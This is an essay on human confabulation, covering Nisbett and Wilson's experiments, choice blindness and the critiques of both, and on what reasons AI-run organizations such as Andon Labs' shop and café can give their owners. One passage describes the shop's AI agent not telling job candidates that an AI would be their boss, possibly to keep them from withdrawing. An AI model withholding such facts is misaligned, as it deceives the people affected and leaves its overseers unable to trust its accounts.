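# Human confabulation and the standard of explanation for AI-run organizations

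## What is a true reason, and why might no institution be able to give one?

In psychology, confabulation means sincerely explaining one's own action by something that did not cause it. The explanation may sound sensible. Neurologists use the same word for patients with brain damage who fill gaps in their memory with invented events. Psychologists extended it to healthy people after experiments, beginning in the 1970s, in which volunteers often seemed to explain their ordinary choices wrongly. The subject matters outside the laboratory because courts, regulators, shareholders and rejected job applicants all ask institutions for reasons, and somebody inside the institution has to supply them. Since 2025 a few companies have also let AI systems run small businesses, and the owners of those businesses want reasons too.

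The word "reason" can mean several things, as an ordinary hiring decision shows. A manager at an insurance firm turns down an applicant for a job handling claims. When a colleague asks why, she says he had too little experience. That is her stated reason, the reason a decider gives when asked, whether or not it was a cause. Suppose, though, that in the same week she hired another man with just as little experience. The main difference between the two was the first man's strong regional accent, and without it he would probably have got the job. The accent is then the true reason, a consideration that caused the decision, so that without it the decision would probably have been different. Suppose also that the first man had lost his licence to handle claims a year earlier and nobody at the firm knew. The lost licence is a justifying reason, because it would make the decision a good one whether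 or not anyone acted on it.

Often a single fact fills all these roles. The applicant lacks experience, the manager rejects him for that reason and says so, and she is right to care about experience. The separate terms are useful only when different facts fill the roles.

Philosophers classify reasons in slightly different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons (also called justifying reasons), which favour or justify an act, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and acts on. It adds explanatory reasons, which explain an act without necessarily justifying or motivating it. In its example, nothing justifies Othello's killing of Desdemona, since she is faithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains what he does. A true reason, as defined above, is closest to an explanatory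 reason, because the accent may never have entered the manager's deliberation, and she might reject the idea that it counted.

Because the definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, a proposed reason can be checked with a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of a case, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. Here one would send the manager a second applicant with the same history and a different accent. The test can miss a reason when either of two would have been enough. If she disliked the accent and also applied a strict rule about experience, either alone would have led her to reject him, so removing just one would change nothing. It is sensible to treat the two together as the true reason, since without both she would probably have hired him.

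The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standing dispute over whether a reasonable but false belief can give someone a justifying reason. Suppose a former employer wrongly told the manager that the applicant had stolen money, and she had every ground to believe it. Objectivists hold that she had no good reason to turn him down, because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that she did, because her reasonable beliefs count too. An institution that acts on a false file is in the same position, so someone who asks it for a justification should make clear whether reasonable but false beliefs count.

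### Confabulation, pretext and honest ignorance

The manager gave "experience" as her reason, but the cause was the accent. She may know that the accent put her off and mention experience to avoid a complaint. Her answer is then a pretext, a stated reason that the decider knows is not the true one. Or she may believe what she says, in which case she is confabulating. Her answer can be worded identically in both cases.

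The difference between pretext and confabulation matters most when someone tries to remedy a bad decision. Pretext is a form of lying, so the usual remedies for lying apply, such as penalties, cross-examination, and a search through a hiring manager's emails for what she told a friend that afternoon. These do little against confabulation. A penalty for dishonesty gives an honest person nothing to change, and she will repeat her answer under oath with complete conviction. Better evidence has to come from somewhere other than her testimony, for instance from a comparison of everyone she hired and rejected over the year, or from a counterfactual test. A record of her reasons made at the time of the decision guards well against excuses invented later, but if she wrote "too little experience" that day and was sincerely wrong, the record preserves her mistake.

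She might also have said, "I can't tell you, he just didn't seem right." That would be honest, because she does not know her true reason and does not claim to. The remedy is to find out the reason, or to change the procedure so that next time she scores candidates against criteria fixed in advance. Pressing her for an answer would be a mistake, because she may give a plausible one and come to believe it. Personnel forms with a compulsory box for "reason for rejection" create the same pressure for every manager.

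An institution's reasons can involve many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Its reason may be that the tax will reduce child obesity, which is also a reason in favour of the tax. Or it may be acting, at least in part, to enrich members who hold shares in a low-sugar drinks business. In both cases, the government tells the public that the tax is meant to reduce obesity. If the shares influenced the decision, whether the announcement is a pretext depends on who in the government knew what. A spokesman who had never heard of the shares would be passing on someone else's pretext in good faith.

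### An organization run by AI

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or force in which AI systems make and carry out most decisions on behalf of human principals, the people with the right to direct it, such as owners, ministers or a board. A company whose owners set a goal and a budget and leave nearly everything else to software qualifies, but one whose staff draft their letters with a chatbot does not.

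The best-documented case so far is a shop. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI systems by giving them real businesses. Its entry in the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In 2025 Andon Labs helped Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, put one of them in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's office. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an AI agent, which is a program that plans and acts by itself through tools such as email. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours,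 hired the staff, and has since run the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

People are still involved in Andon Market. Petersson said that the lab helped with the lease and permits, and SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) quotes the lab as saying that it formally employs everyone who works there, with guaranteed pay. One employee described his supervisor to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for the lab. Andon Market is a small, closely watched example of an AI-run organization, and its owners have an interest in the publicity. Still, it has already produced a decision that anyone would want reasons for.

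In August 2026 the lab announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to termination, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). It then lost track of the policy. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual step, Stan writes. Eventually the lab told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was really the right fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

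Lateness is the stated reason, and under the shop's own policy it is a good justifying reason. It also counts as a true reason, since a punctual worker would probably not have lost the job. But the worker had been late for a long time without losing the job, until the lab sent its message. Without that message the worker would probably have stayed, at least for a while, so an explanation that mentions only the lateness leaves out a cause. The Star also reports that the lab replayed the situation with other AI models, and that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict while weaker ones hesitated more. That test compared different models on the same case. Finding out why Luna made its decision would require keeping the same model and varying the lateness or the wording of the message. Press reports even disagree about which model it was. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan, like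 SFist in April, names Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why the owners would ask

The most obvious motive for asking for a true reason is to correct errors. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of the first weeks, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To prevent more orders like this, the owner has to know why Mona made this one. A list of equipment will fix the problem if Mona had no information about the kitchen, but not if it already had such a list and ignored it. A false reason would therefore lead the owner to fix the wrong thing.

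People also want true reasons so that they can assign responsibility. SFist reported that Luna, when recruiting for the shop, did not tell interviewees at the outset that an AI agent would be their only boss. If this was an oversight, most people would call it a fault in the set-up. If the agent left it out because candidates might have withdrawn, they would call it something close to deception and blame the owners differently. Responsibility for the dismissal is similarly unclear. If the lab's message was the main cause, the lab is far more responsible than the headlines about an AI boss suggested.

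Principals also need true reasons so they can notice when an organization no longer pursues what they want. In a syndicated article in The Star, Petersson warned that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to follow goals, although Stan reports that he denied this episode had shown any such ruthlessness. A lenient manager and a ruthless one may both dismiss somebody who is late for 17 shifts out of 23, but they would treat a worker whose lateness has a medical cause differently. An owner who sees only the dismissal cannot tell which manager the shop has. If the owner knew the true reason, they could make a fair guess at how the manager will treat the next employee.

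For now, Andon Labs can check its agent's logs as well as ask it for reasons. Its founders say they monitor every interaction and analyse the agent's traces, the step-by-step logs of what it did. Stan used the conversation logs to correct the impression that Luna had acted unprompted. Y Combinator lists the lab as a company of ten people, with a handful of agents to watch. In an organization that made thousands of decisions a day, no board could read the logs, and the principals would depend heavily on the reasons the AI systems gave them.

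### The argument against asking for true reasons

One could argue that these owners should not expect true reasons at all. Several philosophers have defended a version of this argument for single systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The argument for whole organizations is as follows.

1. People often report reasons that were not causes of what they did. The support comes from the experiments of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and from later work on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received an option they did not choose and often give reasons for it. How far the claim reaches depends on when, if ever, people do know why they chose.
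2. Institutions learn their reasons from people's reports. The insurance firm "knows" why it rejected the applicant because the manager told the personnel department. Whether files, committees and statistics let an organization know its reasons better than its members know theirs is a separate question, and an empirical one.
3. So no human institution reliably gives true reasons. Anyone weighing this will want to look at courts, which regularly have to decide whether the reason an institution states is the one it acted on.
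4. We accept human institutions all the same. People go on taking jobs, paying taxes and obeying judgments. What the law demands of an institution's stated reasons gives some measure of what that acceptance includes.
5. So true reasons are too much to ask of an AI-run organization, and a weaker standard should do. Two further questions bear on this conclusion: whether AI systems report their own reasons more accurately than people do, and whether there are grounds to hold AI-run organizations to a higher standard than human ones. If a weaker standard is the answer, somebody still has to say what it would require.

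The third step depends heavily on the word "reliably". It is compatible with institutions giving true reasons often, perhaps most of the time, as long as an outsider can't count on getting one in a given case. The step also assumes that nothing between the manager and the rejection letter filters out her mistake. The conclusion needs a further, unstated premise that people may fairly demand no more from AI-run institutions than they put up with from human ones.

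## What did Nisbett and Wilson find when they asked people to explain their choices?

Much of the support for the first step of that argument, that people often misreport their reasons, comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review article by Nisbett and Wilson at the University of Michigan. They began by observing that a person can give her mother's maiden name at once but cannot explain how she remembered it, yet readily answers when asked why she took her job or likes her neighbour. Several cognitive psychologists had already claimed that people cannot observe their own higher mental processes, such as judging, choosing and solving problems. But they had cited no data on those processes, and their claim left it unclear where people's ready answers came from.

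Nisbett and Wilson reviewed older experiments and ran a series of small ones of their own, nearly all with the same design. They changed one thing for some volunteers but not others, compared the groups to see whether the change mattered, and then asked the volunteers whether it had. This kind of counterfactual test on groups can show that a change affected the average answer, but it usually can't show which individuals were affected.

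### Causes that people missed

In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and Nisbett and Wilson expected those who had learned this pair to say "Tide" more often. All eight word pairs they tested had the expected effect, on average doubling the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Asked to explain their answers, the students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs.

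When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson checked these claims with an "awareness ratio", the number of students who reported an influence divided by the number whom the pair probably did influence. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of students who gave the target word without having learned the pair from the number who gave it after learning it. For example, if 4 students out of 40 say "Tide" without the pair and 8 out of 40 say it with the pair, the pair accounts for about four answers. The ratio is then 100% if four students report an influence and 250% if ten do. The actual ratios for the eight words ran from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence that was there, while for at least one word more than twice as many students reported an influence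 as had probably been influenced.

The same arithmetic also supports some of the students' explanations. If the word pair doubled the number of "Tide" answers, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and for them the mother's detergent may have been the whole reason. Even the students it influenced must already have known the brand. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the factors they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so people may often have been right to call something else more important. In such cases the stated reason is incomplete rather than false, as lateness was when Luna dismissed the shop worker.

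The best-known results came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson had tried and failed to influence shoppers through the smell of garments, but they noticed that position mattered. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 378 passers-by to pick the best of four different nightgowns and 52 others to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both studies, shoppers chose the garment on the far right disproportionately often. With the stockings, they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Because the stockings were identical, no difference in knit or weave could have caused anyone's choice of pair.

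In a study of first impressions, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid, intolerant and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version rated all three as attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups strongly denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed instead that these traits had made them like him less. An interviewer who dislikes a candidate could make the same mistake and sincerely report that the candidate speaks badly.

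Older experiments had turned up similar answers. Bibb Latané and John Darley had shown that the more witnesses there are, the less likely people are to help someone in distress, such as a person in another room having what sounds like an epileptic seizure. Latané and Darley asked their volunteers in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the volunteers always denied it. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that people have a strong motive to deny this, so some of the denials may have been insincere.

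A motive is harder to find in an experiment that Nisbett published with Stanley Schachter in 1966. Volunteers took electric shocks of rising strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill and been told that it would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that shocks normally produce. The experimenters expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks, and they took four times as much current as the others. When asked why, one typical volunteer said that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of the twelve said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. When told the theory, the volunteers typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably did reason that way, but that they themselves had not. The theory may be wrong about what went on in their heads, but the description of the pill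 must have made the difference, because nothing else differed between the groups.

People can also misremember their earlier opinions. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on bussing children to integrate schools. A week or two later they placed the students in discussions with a well-prepared student who was secretly working for them and argued against the group's view. Opponents of bussing softened, and most supporters changed sides. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against the earlier forms. On average, the former supporters recalled having been opponents. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their views accurately. The researchers could detect the change only because they had the earlier forms, which is a good argument for making a record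 at the time of a decision.

### Causes that people credited wrongly

The opposite mistake is to name a cause that had no effect. The psychologist Norman Maier observed it in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most could not find the cleverest solution, tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier would casually set a cord in motion as he wandered around, and people typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had found it, they said that it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

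Maier also found that twirling a weight on a cord was a useless hint. Everyone who saw this before the useful hint credited the useless one and denied that the useful one had played any part. This casts doubt on the third of participants who credited the right hint, since they too may have picked whichever hint seemed a likely source of the idea.

Nisbett and Wilson found more mistakes of this kind in their own experiments. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full text, while others read versions that left out a description of the messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the story. Yet 86% of those who had read the description of the crib said it had increased the impact, and two thirds of those who had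 read the description of the baby said it had had some effect.

In another experiment, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jews in large cities, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and some with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction changed their ratings of the film. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Most of the students who saw the blurred picture correctly said it had made no difference, and Nisbett and Wilson called this the only case of reasonably good accuracy among their demonstrations. Another 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read a description of the experiment that assured them the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance had no effect on the predictions, but most of those who read it believed it had.

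Sometimes people said a factor had influenced them to the same degree whether or not it had affected them at all. Nisbett, Eugene Borgida and Amos Tversky asked students to guess how people had behaved on average in three experiments, after telling some of them what one participant had done. This information strongly influenced their guesses in some of the experiments and had no effect in others, but the students reported relying on it moderately in all three.

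### Judging which cause is plausible

To explain these answers, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, rather than consult a memory of how they decided. They may draw on an explicit rule ("I stopped because the light changed"), a belief common in their culture, patterns they think they have noticed in themselves, or a resemblance between the cause and the effect. If the plausible cause was present, they report it.

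Nisbett and Wilson describe a man who enjoyed a party and says he liked the people there. They think he probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies had not been there. He can check this better than a stranger could, because he knows whom he met and whom he dislikes. He cannot observe the people at the party causing his enjoyment, but his reasoning is quick and feels to him like looking inward.

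If this is right, people will report correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there is no other plausible cause. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will correctly say why. People will go wrong when the real cause seems too small or too odd, such as a position on a table, or when it is the absence of something, such as a friendly greeting. Nisbett and Wilson also expected the answers to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget details and fill the gaps with theory. An institution that explains a decision only when somebody appeals months later will therefore probably get a more stereotyped explanation.

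The theory also implies that outsiders should explain a decision as well as the people who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on a candidate for a post as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described her as physically attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and reported how far each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation and a negative number means the two measures tended to move in opposite directions.

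| Rating | Readers' reports against outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports against actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had shaped their judgment of her intelligence, presumably because it is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. But outsiders knew it equally well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other ratings, readers and outsiders made similar errors. Each correlation seems to rest on only five points, one for each fact, so the low figures are rough. The agreement between readers and outsiders is harder to attribute to chance because it appears in all four rows.

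Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a correct report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, experts who describe their methods correctly may have no special insight into their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson found at least some match between the weight that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave to different facts and the weight they actually gave, but such people learn in training how much each fact should count and could recite the rules before seeing a case. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officials to be reasonably accurate for the same reason. An institution whose staff follow clear rules could therefore give true reasons for its decisions without anyone introspecting. Where the rules leave room for judgment, as they did for the insurance manager who turned down the applicant with the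 accent, her account of why she rejected him might be no more accurate than a colleague's guess.

### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. By their own account, this mostly failed, because most of the things they expected to matter had no effect and many that they expected to be irrelevant did matter. Their predictions of the effects were no more accurate than their volunteers' reports. Even so, the experiments can't show how frequently people are wrong in ordinary life, so the "often" in the first step of the argument is not based on a measured rate. Nisbett and Wilson also did not claim that people could never observe how they decide, for instance if they had been trained to pay attention and were interrupted in the middle.

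They also admitted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that some volunteers might have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, considered this second problem serious enough to undermine the data and called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. The second problem fits the Updike study well, because a student asked how a particular paragraph affected him will naturally assume it had some effect.

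In the main early reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that nothing could prove Nisbett and Wilson's claim wrong. Nisbett and Wilson could attribute a mistaken report to a lack of access to the cause, and a correct one to a good guess. The comparison with outsiders partly answers this objection, since the claim would be wrong if people regularly reported their reasons more accurately than outsiders could guess them. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined a mental process, though they held that people know the "contents" of their minds, such as feelings and plans, but not the "processes".

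Smith and Miller's other objections were about method. In most of the experiments each volunteer saw only one version of the situation, and even the experimenters could find the effect only by comparing groups. Nisbett and Lee Ross answered that ordinary life is no different. *In Search of Introspection*, MacCoun's 1983 master's thesis on the dispute, quotes them as saying that "life itself has a between design", meaning that we meet a warm teacher or a cold one and never the same teacher both ways. That is a fair defence of the experiments as a picture of daily life, since the insurance manager, for example, met one applicant with one accent.

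Smith and Miller also questioned the statistics. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged over all their readers, which hides individual differences. Suppose the spilled coffee influenced Ann but not Beth, and each reported this correctly. The averages might still show a small effect and a middling report. Smith and Miller instead compared each reader's ratings with her own reports, and took the result as clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes. MacCoun is more cautious. The correlations were significant but small, and readers who called a fact influential tended to be those whose ratings were above average on it. That is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since nobody could see what the same reader would have thought of the candidate without that fact.

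Later researchers avoided the problem by giving each person many cases, to measure what influenced that person. MacCoun describes several of these studies. Peter White had volunteers rate 32 fictitious people. Those who explained each rating immediately were more accurate on three of five traits than those who explained their ratings a week later, but the advantage disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had. Wright and Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges, then report how they had weighed each feature and estimate how the rest of the family had weighed it. People described their own weighting more accurately than their relatives did, although their relatives had watched them for years. In a second experiment, however, those who had relied heavily on features that most people ignore were less accurate, as one would expect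 from the theory of plausible causes.

Other results supported Nisbett and Wilson. Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. When the women later judged what had affected their mood, their answers differed greatly from what the records showed, and outsiders' answers were almost identical to the women's. Wilson and two colleagues replicated the finding. MacCoun saw no obvious reason for the conflict between these studies and those of White and of Wright and Rip. Part of the reason may be that someone who has just ranked some colleges has less to remember than someone looking back over two months of moods.

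Nisbett held much the same view almost three decades later. In a short essay that reuses the title of the 1977 paper, Nisbett (2006) asked readers whether they knew why they had hired their latest employee over the runner-up, and called people "very unreliable informants" about their own behaviour.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed decades of research and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They set four conditions for a fair test of what people know about their own decisions. A wish to please or to look good should not distort the answers, and the questions should ask about information relevant to the decision, come during it or right after it, and give people the same cues they had when deciding. In their view, many famous experiments fail at least one condition. They also concluded from the later studies that people can explain their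 own behavior better than outsiders can.

One study they discuss is hard to explain by shared theories. Harries and colleagues had family doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug, such as one that lowers blood fats, for 130 imaginary patients, and calculated from the decisions how much weight each doctor gave to age, blood pressure and other facts. Ten months later, each doctor saw twelve bar charts, one of their own weights and eleven of colleagues' weights, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance. Their colleagues had presumably learned much the same rules, so knowing the rules would not have helped doctors tell their own chart from the others. Still, they missed it about half the time.

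Other psychologists thought that Newell and Shanks had gone too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that poor measures limit the evidence for unconscious influence but argued that the review understated that evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) worried that it would lead unwary readers to conclude that no such influences exist.

### Could "it was on the right" be anyone's reason?

The dispute over the stockings is partly about what counts as a reason. Newell and Shanks, who credit the point to Smith and Miller, argue that shoppers were almost certainly not responding to position when they chose. Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed in a fuller report that shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair when it is no worse, she will choose the last of four identical pairs, on the right, and wrongly believe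 it is the best. Position would determine only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks write that calling it an unconscious influence would be as odd as saying that a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. On this account, the shopper was right to say that she chose on quality.

Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers carry over a habit of holding off on the garments they see first. The two sides therefore give almost the same account of how shoppers chose, but disagree about which part of it to call the reason. Newell and Shanks's version is also a hypothesis, because nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way. Some chose other pairs, so not all shoppers can have followed the rule strictly.

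More importantly, even if the rule is right, "quality" is an incomplete answer. The four pairs were equal in quality, and the rule breaks ties in favour of whichever comes last. If the first and last pairs had been swapped, the shopper would probably have chosen the pair that was originally first. She really did believe her pair was better, but she would have believed the same of any pair in that position.

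*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, defends the shoppers on different grounds. It argues that introspection is a way of knowing the process of deciding, and that the stockings' position causes this process but is not part of it. Failing to notice that cause is therefore not a failure of introspection. The article adds that researchers have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back afterwards. This is a good reply to the claim that the stocking study shows people know nothing of their own minds. It offers little to someone who wants an explanation from an institution, because they nearly always ask after the decision and want to know its causes.

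"It was on the right" is not a motivating reason, because no shopper thought that being on the right counted in favour of a pair of stockings. It can still be an explanatory reason, and the example of the insurance manager shows why that matters. Suppose she disliked the applicant's accent, her dislike made his experience look thinner than it was, and she rejected him for his thin experience. She could say, as Newell and Shanks say for the shoppers, that she had correctly reported the belief she acted on, but the applicant would still have lost the job because of his accent.

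A candidate's position in the interview order can do similar harm even if nobody dislikes her. Suppose a hiring panel sees four equally good candidates, one a day from Monday to Thursday, compares each with the one before, and hires Thursday's candidate. No member of the panel could honestly give "she came on Thursday" as a reason, and asking them to introspect harder would be useless. But Monday's candidate has a fair complaint, because she would probably have got the job on a different timetable. The firm could discover the pattern by comparing many rounds of hiring and correct it by drawing lots for the order of interviews.

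## What do people say when asked to explain a choice they did not make?

Nisbett and Wilson could compare groups to show that a factor had an effect, but they could rarely identify a particular person who was wrong on a particular occasion.

Two kinds of experiment let the experimenter check an individual's explanation of a choice against something the individual doesn't know about it. In studies of choice blindness, the experimenter secretly gives people the option they turned down and asks why they chose it. In studies of split-brain patients, who have had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, the experimenter shows a picture to only one half and asks the patient to explain what he did in response.

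Johansson, Hall and colleagues, the group at Lund University in Sweden that introduced choice blindness, wanted to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent study of consciousness, yet no programme of experiments had continued it.

### The wrong photograph

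Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to ask people to explain choices they had not made. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and participants picked it up and explained their choice. On some trials, a second card showing the other woman was hidden behind each photograph. The experimenter slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so participants picked up the face they had rejected. The switch took about two seconds.

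Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs of faces, with swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. The researchers left out two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter handled the cards badly. People noticed 46 of the remaining 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at the faces. Those who set their own pace noticed more swaps, but no more than 27% even among the least similar pairs. Overall, people were no better at spotting swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

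Afterwards the experimenters asked everyone whether anything had seemed odd, and then described an imaginary experiment in which somebody secretly swapped the faces. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed. The experimenters then explained the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped photographs. Even with a generous count that included claims from people who also picked out unswapped photographs, the total was no more than 26% of the swaps.

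The researchers had also asked for reasons after three trials without a swap, so they could compare the two sets of explanations. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found the two sets equally certain, detailed and emotional. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh or to be unable to give a reason. The one difference was that they more often questioned their own motives aloud, though in only 5% of cases. The group's overview, *Choice Blindness*, reports that a later comparison of the words people used also found very few differences.

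The three raters then judged which face each explanation fitted, and counted only the cases on which they all agreed. Some explanations could only be about the woman the participant had not chosen, such as when somebody who had picked a blonde said that he chose her for her dark hair. This is clearly confabulation, since dark hair cannot have caused him to pick a blonde. Other explanations could only be about the original choice, such as when somebody holding the picture of a solemn woman said that he chose her because she smiled. Remarks such as "she has a nice face" would fit either woman.

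These results fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people work out a plausible cause when asked for a reason. A person holding a photograph can easily find something to like in it. Johansson and colleagues also suggested that if false explanations sound just like ordinary ones, people may produce both in the same way. In that case, the claim that ordinary explanations are truthful reports would need an argument.

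That conclusion goes further than the evidence. After a swap, the participant has no true reason for choosing the woman in the picture, because he did not choose her. After a trial without a swap he may have one, and if he picked a dark-haired woman for her hair, he will say so in the same words and with the same confidence. The experiment shows that a listener cannot tell the two cases apart by how confident or specific the speaker is. This is a problem for anyone who interviews a manager to find out why he rejected a candidate, because interviewers commonly treat a confident, detailed answer as a sign of truth.

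### Jam, pensions and politics

Faces might be a special case, since people find them hard to put into words. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore set up a tasting stall in a Lund supermarket and posed as consultants checking the quality of its jam and tea. They used jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, with a different jam in each half. While one experimenter asked the shopper to rate a sample, the other closed the jar and turned it over. The shopper then named her favourite, tasted again from the same jar, which now held the other jam on top, and explained why she liked it better.

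The analysis covered 177 shoppers, each of whom had one sample swapped. About 14% noticed the swap immediately, for both jam and tea, and another 6 to 7% said at the end that they had noticed. About 12% more said the second sample was stronger, weaker or sweeter, but didn't realise it was a different product. Even if all three groups are counted, which is generous, shoppers detected only about a third of the swaps. They did better when the flavours were less alike, but they still detected fewer than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between teas that smelled of mango and of the aniseed drink Pernod.

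McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, applied the method to a choice that people take more seriously. They recruited 100 people through Irish universities and gave them brochures from fictional pension companies. In each of five rounds, participants divided an imaginary contribution among three to six funds, spending nearly five minutes on each portfolio. About five seconds after they handed in the form, the portfolio appeared on a screen and they explained why they had picked each fund. In two of the rounds, the researchers replaced one fund on the screen with one the participant had not chosen. The first replacement resembled the original, and the second had a very different level of risk.

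People detected between 28.5% and 37.2% of the replacements. This is a range because the experiment ended as soon as someone detected a replacement. The higher figure assumes that everyone who detected the subtle replacement would also have detected the crude one.

| What people chose between | People | Swaps detected by any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns on a screen | 20 | 19% |
| Women's faces on a screen | 22 | 32% |
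| Men's faces on a screen | 18 | 37% |
| Women's faces on cards | 118 | up to 26% |
| Jam | 177 (with tea) | 33% |
| Tea | 177 (with jam) | 32% |
| Pension funds | 98 | 28.5–37.2% |

The table gives the share of swaps that people caught. Each shopper had only one swap, so for jam and tea this is also the share of people who caught one. People in the other experiments had several, so the figures understate how many people caught at least one. In the screen experiment with women's faces, for example, 13 of the 22 participants caught at least one of the five swaps. The rates also depend on what each team counted as catching a swap. Hall and colleagues included shoppers who merely thought the jam tasted different, a kind of detection that isn't possible with photographs.

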